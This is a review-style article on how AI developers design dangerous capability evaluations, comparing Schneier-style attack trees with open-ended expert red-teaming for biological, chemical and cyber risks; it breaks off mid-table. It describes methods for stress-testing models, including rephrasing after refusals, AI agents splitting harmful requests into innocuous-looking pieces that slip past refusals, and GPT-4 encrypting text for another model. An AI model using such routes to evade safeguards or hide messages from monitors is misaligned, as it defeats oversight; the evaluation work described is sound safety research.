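# Attack trees and open-ended probing in dangerous capability evaluations

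## What are attack trees and open-ended probing?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or mounting a major cyberattack. Attack trees and open-ended probing are two ways of deciding what such a test should contain. To build an attack tree, evaluators write down a harmful goal and break it into the steps an attacker would have to take. They then test the model on those steps. In open-ended probing, specialists question the model about whatever they think is worth asking. Attack trees come from computer security, which took them from reliability engineering. Open-ended probing is a form of red-teaming, in which friendly testers play the adversary.

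### What the evaluations are for

The term "dangerous capability evaluations" dates from the early 2020s. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) distinguished these evaluations, which test what a model could do, from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it tends to use its abilities for harm. Both were meant to inform decisions about training, releasing and securing models.

Several developers have since tied the tests to written commitments. An April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described how a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then checks whether its model has any of them. One such capability is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*,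 Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said the company's tests should trigger some time before a capability becomes exploitable, and that a trigger commits the company to restrict deployment or tighten security.

A model that can recite a microbiology textbook adds little danger if the textbook is in every university library. For this reason, developers tend to define their capability thresholds in terms of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools already available (the baseline). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose CBRN threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

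In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift as a ratio, *U* = (performance with the model) / (performance without it). A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people could do nothing without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

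Measuring knowledge and measuring uplift can lead to different verdicts. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had people with a little relevant education write attack plans, some using a model and others only a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study found expert-level instruction across the CBRN domains but confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. An evaluator who tested only whether the model could teach like an expert would have flagged every domain.

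Uplift also depends on who is using the model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asks in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, given the expertise, money and materials the actor already has. Even with the actor specified, the answer can differ between written tasks and laboratory work. CSIS contrasts a large gain in written protocols with a wet-lab trial that found no significant effect. An evaluator therefore needs a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what route, with what resources and to what effect. An attack tree is a diagram of these routes.

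### Opening a safe

The standard introduction to attack trees is *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. His example is a thief who wants to open a safe. That goal goes at the top of the diagram, with four ways of reaching it below: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed improperly so that it opens easily later. The goal is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Learning the combination branches further, since the thief might find it written down or get it from the owner by bribery, threats, blackmail or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the thief has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

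A step with nothing below it is a leaf, and the analyst gives each leaf a value. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one of its children (the nodes directly below it) is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In Schneier's example, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

Costs give more information than a yes or no. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, assuming the thief chooses the cheapest option. An AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, because the thief has to pay for every step. The table applies both rules to the safe, using illustrative values. Most of the leaf values come from Schneier's patent *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), which uses the same example. The patent and the article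 have the costs of bribing and threatening the opposite way round, and the table follows the article for those two.

| Node | Type | Special equipment? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open the safe** | OR | | **$10,000** |
| – Cut it open | leaf | yes | $10,000 |
| – Pick the lock | leaf | yes | $30,000 |
| – Have it installed improperly | leaf | no | $100,000 |
| – Learn the combination | OR | | $20,000 |
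| – – Find it written down | leaf | no | $75,000 |
| – – Get it from someone who knows it | OR | | $20,000 |
| – – – Bribe | leaf | no | $20,000 |
| – – – Threaten | leaf | no | $60,000 |
| – – – Blackmail | leaf | no | $100,000 |
| – – – Eavesdrop | AND | yes | $60,000 |
| – – – – Listen to the conversation | leaf | yes | $20,000 |
| – – – – Get the person to say the combination | leaf | no | $40,000 |

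The calculation runs from the bottom up. Eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from someone is the $20,000 bribe. This is also cheaper than finding the combination written down, so learning the combination costs $20,000. Cutting the safe open costs only $10,000, so that is the cost of the goal.

Schneier then uses the tree to test a defence. A thief without special equipment can't cut the safe open, pick the lock or eavesdrop, so the cheapest attack is a $20,000 bribe. If the person who knows the combination gets a pay rise that pushes the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes a threat, which costs $60,000, "presumably to hire the thugs", Schneier writes. The pay rise adds $60,000 to the price of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, because the thief can switch to threats. It makes no difference against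 a thief who owns cutting equipment, who can still open the safe for $10,000.

Schneier insists that an attack tree is useful only if you also know the attackers' skill, access, money and tolerance for risk. For example, organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students probably won't resort to blackmail.

By the same arithmetic, making one step cheaper may not make the whole attack cheaper. If a new tool halves the cost of picking the lock, from $30,000 to $15,000, a thief who can cut metal can still open the safe for $10,000, so the tool makes no difference. For a thief who can pick locks but not cut metal, the cost of opening the safe falls from $20,000 to $15,000. An AI model that makes one step of an attack easier is much like that tool, and a test of that step alone cannot show whether the whole attack has become easier. Leaves can also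 have probabilities instead of costs, but these need different rules, especially where success at one step affects the chances at another.

### Building a tree, and what it may leave out

Schneier tells analysts to start by listing the attacker's possible goals and giving each its own tree. They then try to think of every attack against each goal, add those attacks to the tree, and repeat the process down the branches. Next they give the tree to someone else, who adds whatever comes to mind, and the work continues, possibly for several months. Schneier concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack", but says analysts get better with practice.

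An OR node in an attack tree takes the value of its cheapest child, so if the other values are right, a forgotten alternative can only make the target look harder to attack than it is. (A forgotten step under an AND node makes an attack look too cheap.) For example, the security engineer Adam Shostack points out in *Threat Modeling* (2014) that a tree for a safe may well lack the branch "pour liquid nitrogen on the metal, then hit with a hammer". Drawing the tree prompts good questions, but nobody knows how many nodes a branch should have, so nobody knows when the tree is finished.

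Schneier's patent contains a partial remedy. The analyst adds a leaf for "unknown attack" under the OR nodes and estimates its cost from the effort spent looking for attacks so far. The estimate is low after a brief search and high after a long one that leaves the analyst reasonably sure of having missed nothing. The leaf makes the gap explicit, but its estimated cost reflects the analyst's diligence and confidence more than any property of the safe.

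Schneier argues that people need some structure when they list threats, because without it they only list them until they run out of ideas. His favourite example, which he repeats in the blog post *$3.2 Million Jewelry Store Theft*, is a gang of thieves who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. The owners had put alarms on the doors and windows. In the book *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier presents the attack tree as his invention for helping with failures of this kind, though a tree whose author never thought of the walls would have failed in the same way. His tree for PGP, an email encryption program, is better evidence. Users worried about the length of the encryption key, but when Schneier set out the ways to read someone's mail, recording keystrokes or tampering with the program on the victim's computer looked far easier than breaking the encryption.

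According to the patent, a tree also lets analysts work on separate branches without being expert in the others, and lets a manager hide the details of one branch from people working on another. This is useful for weapons work, where few people should see the whole picture.

### Origins and relatives

Schneier's claim to have invented the attack tree needs qualification. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces the idea to Weiss in 1991 and Amoroso in 1994, who adapted tree diagrams from reliability engineering to security under names such as "threat trees". A later survey, *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), describes Weiss's formalism as identical to Schneier's but largely unnoticed until Schneier wrote. The 2013 survey dates the term "attack tree" to a 1998 paper, but Schneier's patent uses it throughout and goes back to a December 1996 application.

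Schneier and three co-authors wrote *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998). The paper describes adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, then compares these with a system's vulnerabilities to identify actual threats. *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by the software vendor Amenaza, quotes the paper as stating that the US National Security Agency sponsored the group behind the work. Two of the four authors worked for the agency. Schneier made the attack tree famous, but he probably did not work on it alone.

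Attack trees are easy to confuse with three related diagrams. A fault tree has the same AND and OR structure, but its leaves are accidents and component failures rather than an intelligent adversary's choices. An event tree runs in the opposite direction, branching forward from a first event through what could follow. A threat chain is a single sequence of stages, all of which the attacker must complete, so it is in effect a tree with one AND node and no alternatives.

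The difference between a tree and a chain matters in practice because AI evaluators often work with chains. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, specify for each weapon domain a sequence of broad stages such as acquiring resources, production and deployment. A chain is simpler to test and score, but it tends to make attacks look harder than they are. Suppose an analyst modelled the safe only as the eavesdropping sequence. Opening it would appear to cost $60,000, and an owner who never spoke the combination aloud would appear to have prevented the attack. The full tree shows that the cheapest attack costs $10,000 and that the owner's silence doesn't prevent it. Blocking one link of a chain stops the attacker only if every other route in the tree needs that link too. Some chains allow a choice of methods within a stage, which reduces the problem, but the alternatives aren't recorded unless someone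 lists them.

### Open-ended probing

Open-ended probing is freeform red-teaming, in which testers choose their own questions and follow up on what they find, without needing to draw an attack tree first. A virologist might notice that a model answers one question surprisingly well, press further, rephrase after a refusal, and end up testing something that no one had planned to test.

Attack trees and open-ended probing differ in when evaluators decide what to test, more than in the kind of test they use. With a tree, evaluators commit to a list of steps before testing begins, while in open-ended probing they develop the list as they test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials as the principal methods for evaluating misuse. An evaluator could apply any of these to a leaf of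 a tree, or ask a red team to spend a week on one branch.

Probing is good at producing existence proofs, which show that a model can do something at least once. Gupta and colleagues value it for this and for finding unexpected failures, but doubt that it can show by itself whether a model gives systematic uplift to a whole population of non-experts. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize current practice more harshly. They say that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether anyone could use it, and that the reports rarely include a baseline. Omitting the baseline seems to be more a habit than a necessity, since a red team could attempt the same tasks with a search engine instead of the model. An attack tree doesn't supply a baseline automatically either, because someone still has to estimate each leaf both with and without the model.

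### The two questions in dispute

Evaluators disagree, first, about coverage, the share of relevant routes, steps and actors that an evaluation examines. The argument for trees goes back to Schneier's patent, according to which analysis by expert intuition is neither comprehensive nor systematic, because each expert has experience of only some kinds of attack. The liquid nitrogen example supports probing, since a list drawn up in advance contains only what its writers thought of, and a curious tester may find what they missed. Neither side can measure coverage directly, because no one has a full list of routes.

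The other dispute is about defensibility, meaning whether a conclusion survives a challenge from someone who doubts it. "This model can do it" is fairly easy to defend, since one good demonstration may be enough, but "this model is safe to release" is much harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a premise that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often rely on: if a model does not show a capability in testing, it probably cannot cause harm with it. A sceptic can attack that premise whichever approach the evaluators took. They can look for a missing branch or a badly judged leaf in an attack tree, or ask what the testers never tried during open-ended probing, when the testers may have no record to answer from.

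## How have misuse goals been broken down to test AI models?

Few of the schemes evaluators have published for AI testing are attack trees in Schneier's sense, because most have no rule for calculating the goal's value from the values of the leaves. Some are threat chains, and others are lists of questions sorted under headings. An evaluator can use a sorted list to see which stage of an attack a model helps with most, but not whether that help makes the whole attack easier.

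### The trouble with loose questions

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation (BBG) framework breaks down biological threats in unusual detail, though so far it covers only bacteria. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to different models. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) find three faults in earlier biosecurity benchmarks: the questions are scattered, there is no distinction between types of attacker, and the focus is too narrowly on biology.

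Scattered questions can make a model look safer than it is. A model might fail 75% of them, but the 25% it gets right could add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. Scattered questions can also exaggerate the danger, because if ten or twenty of them depend on the same underlying skill, a single improvement in the model raises its score on all of them.

Ackerman and colleagues also imagine two models that take a 100-question test. One gets 40 right and the other 50, so the second looks more dangerous. Then they sort the questions into ten groups, each measuring a different aspect of risk. The first model has four right answers in every group, while the second has full marks in five groups and nothing in the rest. They leave open which model is more dangerous. The first would probably be more worrying if the groups were steps that an attacker had to complete together,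 and the second if they were alternatives. Deciding between the models therefore requires both the score for each group and a record of how the groups connect.

Ackerman and colleagues say that a state weapons programme and a small extremist cell would ask a model very different things, and they think earlier benchmarks lean towards sophisticated attackers. They think low-skilled attackers deserve more attention because such attackers are more likely to try, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do a lot of harm. They also point out that someone planning a biological attack has to choose a target and avoid getting caught, as well as deal with the biology. They argue that evaluations should include the decision to attempt an attack, because access to a model might make someone more confident of succeeding.

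Some evidence suggests that high scores on loose questions needn't mean much uplift. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. Those models are now old, so the finding is more useful as a warning about the test than as evidence of how much uplift current AI provides.

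### Five levels

The BBG framework has five levels, from broad activities down to the exact words a tester types. The table defines each level and gives an invented equivalent for Schneier's safe.

| Level | Definition | Equivalent for the safe |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity | Learning the combination |
| Element | A part of a category | Getting it from someone who knows it |
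| Task | A specific activity that helps to complete an element | Choosing whom to bribe |
| Query | A question an attacker might ask in order to do the task | Who in a shop usually knows the combination? |
| Prompt | The exact wording given to the model | "List the jobs in a small jewellery shop that usually involve opening the safe." |

The research team drafted the upper levels, and ten biosecurity experts corrected the draft. The final version had 9 categories and 27 elements. The same experts then listed 117 tasks. They marked each as essential or merely helpful, noted whether it applied only to certain agents, objectives or routes, and guessed how much AI could contribute.

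Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote 2,991 queries. The non-experts, mostly at graduate-student level with little background in biology, were included to imitate attackers without technical training. At least three people worked on each task, and at least five on the tasks where the experts expected AI to help most. The team then removed queries that were unclear or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

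The main argument for the hierarchy is that evaluators can trace any answer back to the step it would help with, because each prompt belongs to a query and each query to a task. This lets them add up results for a task or a whole category and see where a model helps most. If a new technology changes one step, they can revise that part and keep the rest. Critics can also dispute individual steps, which they can't easily do with a set of unconnected questions.

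Ackerman and colleagues share the ordered list of tasks only with vetted users, because it might serve as a blueprint for an attack, and they omit the details of four of the nine categories from the public version. These precautions seem reasonable, but they mean that most outsiders can check only the headings.

The team originally had a "biothreat chain" in mind but changed the name to "schema" after experts' comments showed that the process often loops back on itself and has alternative routes. The schema is best described as a categorized list of questions that contains parts of a tree. It lists several alternative routes for one part of acquisition, and the label "essential" works rather like membership of an AND node. But it has no formal AND or OR nodes, no values on the leaves and no rule for combining them.

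The hierarchy also can't guarantee that it covers every route to an attack. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who worked on it had planned or carried out a biological attack, so they relied on past cases and deduction. They accept that a motivated attacker might find a route they missed, and therefore recommend using benchmarks together with red-teaming.

### What survived, and what one model did

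*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned the hierarchy into a test. They gathered over 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, checking quality and discarding prompts that wouldn't reveal uplift. So even this highly structured test includes some questions from people role-playing attackers.

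To check for uplift, the team looked at whether someone could easily answer the prompt with ordinary search tools. A prompt could pass if the information might not be online, if it called for more analysis than a simple search provides, if finding everything would take hours, or if the search gave a wrong answer. Prompts are therefore chosen by comparison with search, but the comparison is rough because a prompt that saves an attacker a few hours counts the same as one whose answer isn't online.

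Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) reported the first model test in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They tested a single open-source model, which they don't name because it declined only about 8.1% of the prompts. The testers were deliberately trying to get past its safeguards, so an ordinary user would probably have met more refusals.

Fifteen experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and danger, each from 0 to 10. (The paper's name for the danger scale is "safety", although a high score means an unsafe answer.) They also rated how novel each answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it. The team set a threshold of 6 for a cautious evaluator and 8 for a more tolerant one.

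| Measure | Answers scoring 6 or more | Answers scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually right but often left out too much for anyone to carry out the task. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk and gave it a B+ by the cautious standard and an A- by the tolerant one.

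The paper's upper bound on risk is the share of answers that passed either on danger or on both accuracy and completeness. At the cautious threshold, the reported share is 47.6% overall but ranges from 75.9% to 94.4% across categories, which is impossible because an average can't be lower than all the figures that go into it. The mistake is almost certainly in the category figures. Every answer counted must pass on danger or completeness, and those two shares add up to only 60.1%, so the overall share can't be higher than that. The F grades that the paper gives every category on this measure are therefore unreliable.

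The team also combined all the ratings into a weighted risk score. On this score, 19.4% of the answers about choosing a target passed the cautious threshold, the highest share of any category. That fits the argument that a benchmark should look beyond biology. Operational security, which is also mostly non-biological, had the lowest share at 3.4%, but judging from the paper's percentages, this was one answer out of 29. Ackerman and colleagues saw no drastic difference between categories.

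A larger problem is that the pilot reports its results as percentages and letter grades, which is close to what the first paper criticized. One in ten answers was accurate, complete and dangerous by the cautious standard. Those answers might be of little use if they were scattered across the schema, but the low total would be misleading if they covered one task from beginning to end. The hierarchy makes it possible to check which is the case, and the team suggests reviewing the 124 answers with the highest risk scores, but the published results are broken down only by category. The pilot also didn't compare attempts at a task with and without the model, so it doesn't yield the kind of uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

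### Looking for the expensive steps

The defence company Lockheed Martin divided a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to stealing data or doing damage. This breakdown was standard in cybersecurity before anyone wanted to test AI models with it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, attaches costs to the stages. It argues that the main danger from AI in this field is a sharp fall in the cost of steps that used to be too slow or too difficult for most attackers.

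Their method starts with a "basket" of seven typical types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. They chose these based on over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and other incident data. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take a large share of an attacker's resources. Evaluators would test how much a model reduces the resources needed for those stages and combine the results into a "cost differential score".

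To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen major attacks since 2010. For each stage of an attack, the experts gave a range for how many days a median-skilled Google specialist would need to repeat it without AI, and a range for any other costs. The team converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates, and for the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented on them.

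| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives (theft or damage) | 5 | 17.6% |

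A single case, the 2020 SolarWinds attack, accounts for much of the last figure, which falls to 11.0% without it.

The safe example illustrates the reasoning behind the 10% rule. Eavesdropping costs $60,000, of which $20,000 is for listening to the conversation. A tool that halved the cost of listening would bring the attack down to $50,000. In a chain, help with one stage can never save more than that stage's share of the total. If a stage takes less than 10% of the resources, even a model that removed the need for all of them would reduce the total by less than 10%.

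Savings on several small stages could still add up to a large one, so the rule may miss a model that is moderately useful at every stage. The dollar figures also assume a competent professional. Installation took only 3.2% of the resources on average, but an amateur who didn't know how to do it would still be stuck there. A model that explained installation could help that amateur more than one that halved the cost of weaponization. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how much skill a stage still requires when the attacker has AI, but their definition of a bottleneck doesn't include that measure.

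Each of the seven attacks in the basket is a chain. Together they are nearly the branches of a tree, since an attacker can choose among them, which makes the basket better than a single chain. But the team doesn't join them under an OR node or ask which would be cheapest once AI had changed the costs. Halving the cost of one attack might make no difference to an attacker who already has an easier way in, like the thief with cutting equipment.

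The published test also stops before the final stage of the method. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, 50 private hacking puzzles that they had matched to the bottlenecks. The model solved 11, with success rates of 40% on puzzles about avoiding detection and 6.25% on those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The team linked the 40% rate mainly to installation and command and control, the two stages that took the smallest shares in the expert survey, so the model seems to have done best where it could save an attacker the least. But a solve rate doesn't show how many days of an expert's time the model would save, and the team doesn't report a cost differential score.

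Other work has adopted the attack chain more than the costs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapts the diagram from Rodriguez and colleagues to show that AI can now support attackers at several stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explicitly treats the phases as an AND node, with a probability for each phase. SaferAI, a non-profit, has built cyber risk models that combine estimates for individual steps.

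In an updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use puzzles that test separate skills to gauge how much a model could help a human attacker. To test whether a model could attack by itself, they have it carry out the whole attack sequence in realistic environments. Using two kinds of test makes sense up to a point, because a person can handle the steps that a model does poorly, while a model working alone has to get through all of them.

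### Attackers in the frameworks, stages in the tests

The thresholds that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes from developers' safety frameworks specify an attacker and an outcome, rather than a threshold for each stage of an attack. The Emirati company G42, for example, sets its threshold at helping someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Its framework lists tests of increasing realism, from published question sets to safe laboratory experiments with human participants, but does not divide the weapon's development into stages.

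*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frameworks as of April 2026. The table shows some of the descriptions for CBRN weapons.

| Developer | Framework date | Attackers described |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
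| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Meta | April 2026 | Low- and moderate-skill actors; well-resourced groups of highly skilled ones |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | People with a STEM education; experts at PhD level |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | 2024–2025 | None |

These descriptions affect which steps in a breakdown count as difficult, because a step that stops a novice may be routine for someone with a PhD. Terms like "moderate skill" and "well-resourced" leave evaluators a lot of room to decide. Magic, a smaller developer, is much more specific in its cyber threshold, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

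The nearest thing to a shared industry list of stages is in a December 2024 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum. The brief sorts biological evaluations by method (benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies) and by domain (scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and the automation of biological work). Hazardous biological knowledge is the only domain it divides into steps. It lists six: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. It draws these from earlier work, including a similar five-step scheme by OpenAI.

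An attacker wouldn't necessarily need all six steps, such as design, which covers new or enhanced agents, or amplify, which covers making an attack's effects worse, for instance with an online manipulation campaign. The Forum doesn't say which steps are optional or what the alternatives are within a step, since its list is meant for sorting tests. The BBG schema is similar but covers the attacker's decisions in more detail, with separate categories for choosing this type of weapon, a target and an agent. It also has a category for operational security that applies to every stage. An evaluator who used only the Forum's list could easily forget to test whether a model helps people avoid detection after they buy supplies.

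Readers of a developer's safety report also need to know why a test of one step is relevant to the threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, gives sample wording that explains this. The sample describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and identifies specialised laboratory technique as a major barrier for them. PhD-level advice on technique would therefore be worrying, so the developer tests for it. This sets out a single path from attacker to obstacle to test, so a sceptic can at least see and dispute the assumption about the obstacle, which isn't possible when a report gives only a benchmark score.

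*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), is more ambitious. One design principle is that its tasks should correspond to steps on a path to harm, or threat chain, so that evaluators can use them together to estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. The estimate depends on whether the tasks include every necessary step and whether a model that passes them separately can also connect them.

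### Breaking up the answer instead of the question

Evaluators can also have people attempt a whole plan and use the stages only to grade it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, with only their assigned model to help them. Experts had drawn up 14 indicators covering the stages of the work, each weighted by importance, and graders marked each one pass or fail.

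This way, participants have to work out the steps and how they fit together, which they wouldn't have to do if they were given a list of separate questions. One weakness of the scoring is that it adds up points, whereas an AND node fails if any part of it fails. A plan for eavesdropping on the safe's owner might earn good marks for the listening equipment but include no way of getting the owner to say the combination, so the safe would stay shut. Beam's developers used "sequential" as well as individual values in their scoring, perhaps for this reason.

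The developers concluded that neither of the models they compared gave novices material uplift, but noted that the sample was small and had a significant outlier. A small sample could easily miss a real effect, so it is a poor basis for ruling out uplift. The study also included no laboratory work, so the marks apply only to the plans, not to what anyone could have done with them. The developers acknowledge these limits and treat the result as one piece of evidence among several.

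### A criticism of task lists

Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) object in *BioVeil MATRIX* that the BBG framework is "primarily task-centric". They say it has no scale for how far a model's help has escalated and no general account of how misuse develops from start to finish. Their own scheme follows the format of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that security teams use. The scheme has 10 tactics (an adversary's aims) and 22 techniques for achieving them. Its entries describe how AI systems behave and how people use them, whereas the BBG tasks describe what an attacker has to do.

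Provatas and colleagues' experiments show why the difference might matter. They compared two AI agents built for biology with three general chatbots on ten types of misuse-related request, scoring responses from 0 for a refusal to 3 for something close to a workable procedure. The agents scored 2 or 3 on every type, while the chatbots mostly refused. The researchers suspect that an agent splits a request into smaller pieces that look harmless one at a time, and so continues where a chatbot would refuse.

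If so, an evaluator who sends a model one prompt for each task could miss a danger that appears only when a system splits up the task itself. But the comparison supports this fairly weakly. The prompts weren't uniform, and the two agents helped to draft them, which may have favoured requests that the agents would accept. The products also differed in ways other than whether they were agents. A second experiment controlled for that by running the same underlying model with and without an agent's tools on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. The tools raised the score from 74.6% to 78.5%, a much smaller difference than in the first comparison, and one in correct answers rather than refusals.

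The criticism that BBG ignores the course of an attack seems unfair, since its nine categories run from the decision to use a weapon through to delivery. The criticism about agents is stronger, and Ackerman and colleagues had already conceded most of it. They wrote that their benchmarks don't account for models connected to advanced biological tools, and that later versions would have to consider agents more fully. The BioVeil matrix doesn't show how the steps connect either. It is another categorized list, and an evaluator who found that an agent displayed five of the 22 techniques couldn't tell from the matrix whether those five were enough to cause harm.

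## How does open-ended probing work, and what can it show?

Open-ended probing needs no list of steps, but someone still has to choose the testers, decide which version of the model they test, tell them roughly what to look for, and judge how serious their findings are. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI does this with outside specialists.

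### From choosing testers to rating findings

OpenAI's staff first pick the subjects to test, based on early test results, problems with past models and the areas where they expect the new model to be better. Ideally, they pair each subject with a few starting questions about who might harm whom, and how. For CBRN weapons, they ask how the model might affect the creation of a threat, and whether it changes the speed, cost or expertise involved. So even open-ended probing tends to begin with a rough threat model, though not one broken down into steps. The specialists can widen or narrow the subjects once they start.

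Which testers to recruit depends on the topics they will probe. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, but for its image generator DALL-E 3 it cared more about misinformation and bias. Outside testers bring specialist knowledge and have less of a stake in a reassuring result, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

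Staff then decide which version of the model to provide. A version without safeguards is useful for finding out what the model could do if misused, but early versions are often less helpful and harder to use than the finished product, so they can understate its abilities. The released version shows what an ordinary user would encounter, but a tester who gets a refusal from it learns little about the underlying ability. The interface also affects the results, because a chat window encourages people to explore, while a form built for labelling data steers them towards set tasks.

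For exploratory work, testers often get open-ended instructions that let them test the model however they like. OpenAI has them record each finding, usually in a specific format. A record typically includes the prompt and response (or the whole conversation), the type of risk, a severity rating such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose the rating. Staff then check the findings against company policy. If no policy covers a finding, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

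Some findings become tests that staff can easily repeat on later models. For example, red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, so OpenAI built evaluations of whether it could encrypt or compress a text for another model to decrypt. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues suggest that a worrying result on an automated test in one field can also prompt a red team to look for similar problems in another.

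### Anthropic's 150 hours

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is an early account of probing for biological risks. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing whether its model could produce harmful biological information. They began by defining what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be. The experts then worked with the model through a secure interface that lacked the monitoring Anthropic applies to public use.

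The probing showed that the model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied but frequent in some. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could make misuse faster than it would be with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing fast, and that serious risks might arrive within two or three years.

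The finding about expert-level knowledge shows that the model can produce it, and roughly how often. The conclusion about speed is a claim about uplift, and the evidence for it is weaker because Anthropic relied on the experts' judgement instead of a measured baseline. A comparison with a search engine was among the experiments it still wanted to run. Anthropic also noted that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer is some way short of a usable plan. It withheld the details because they were too sensitive, so outsiders couldn't tell which areas worried the experts.

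### What the late-2026 system cards report

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes expert red-teaming and a related team exercise. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's account of a new kind of probing. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results of further team exercises from Anthropic's November card.

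| Model and exercise | People | Time | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, expert red-teaming | Three chemistry experts; number of biology experts not stated | Not stated | No expert rated it level with a world-leading specialist |
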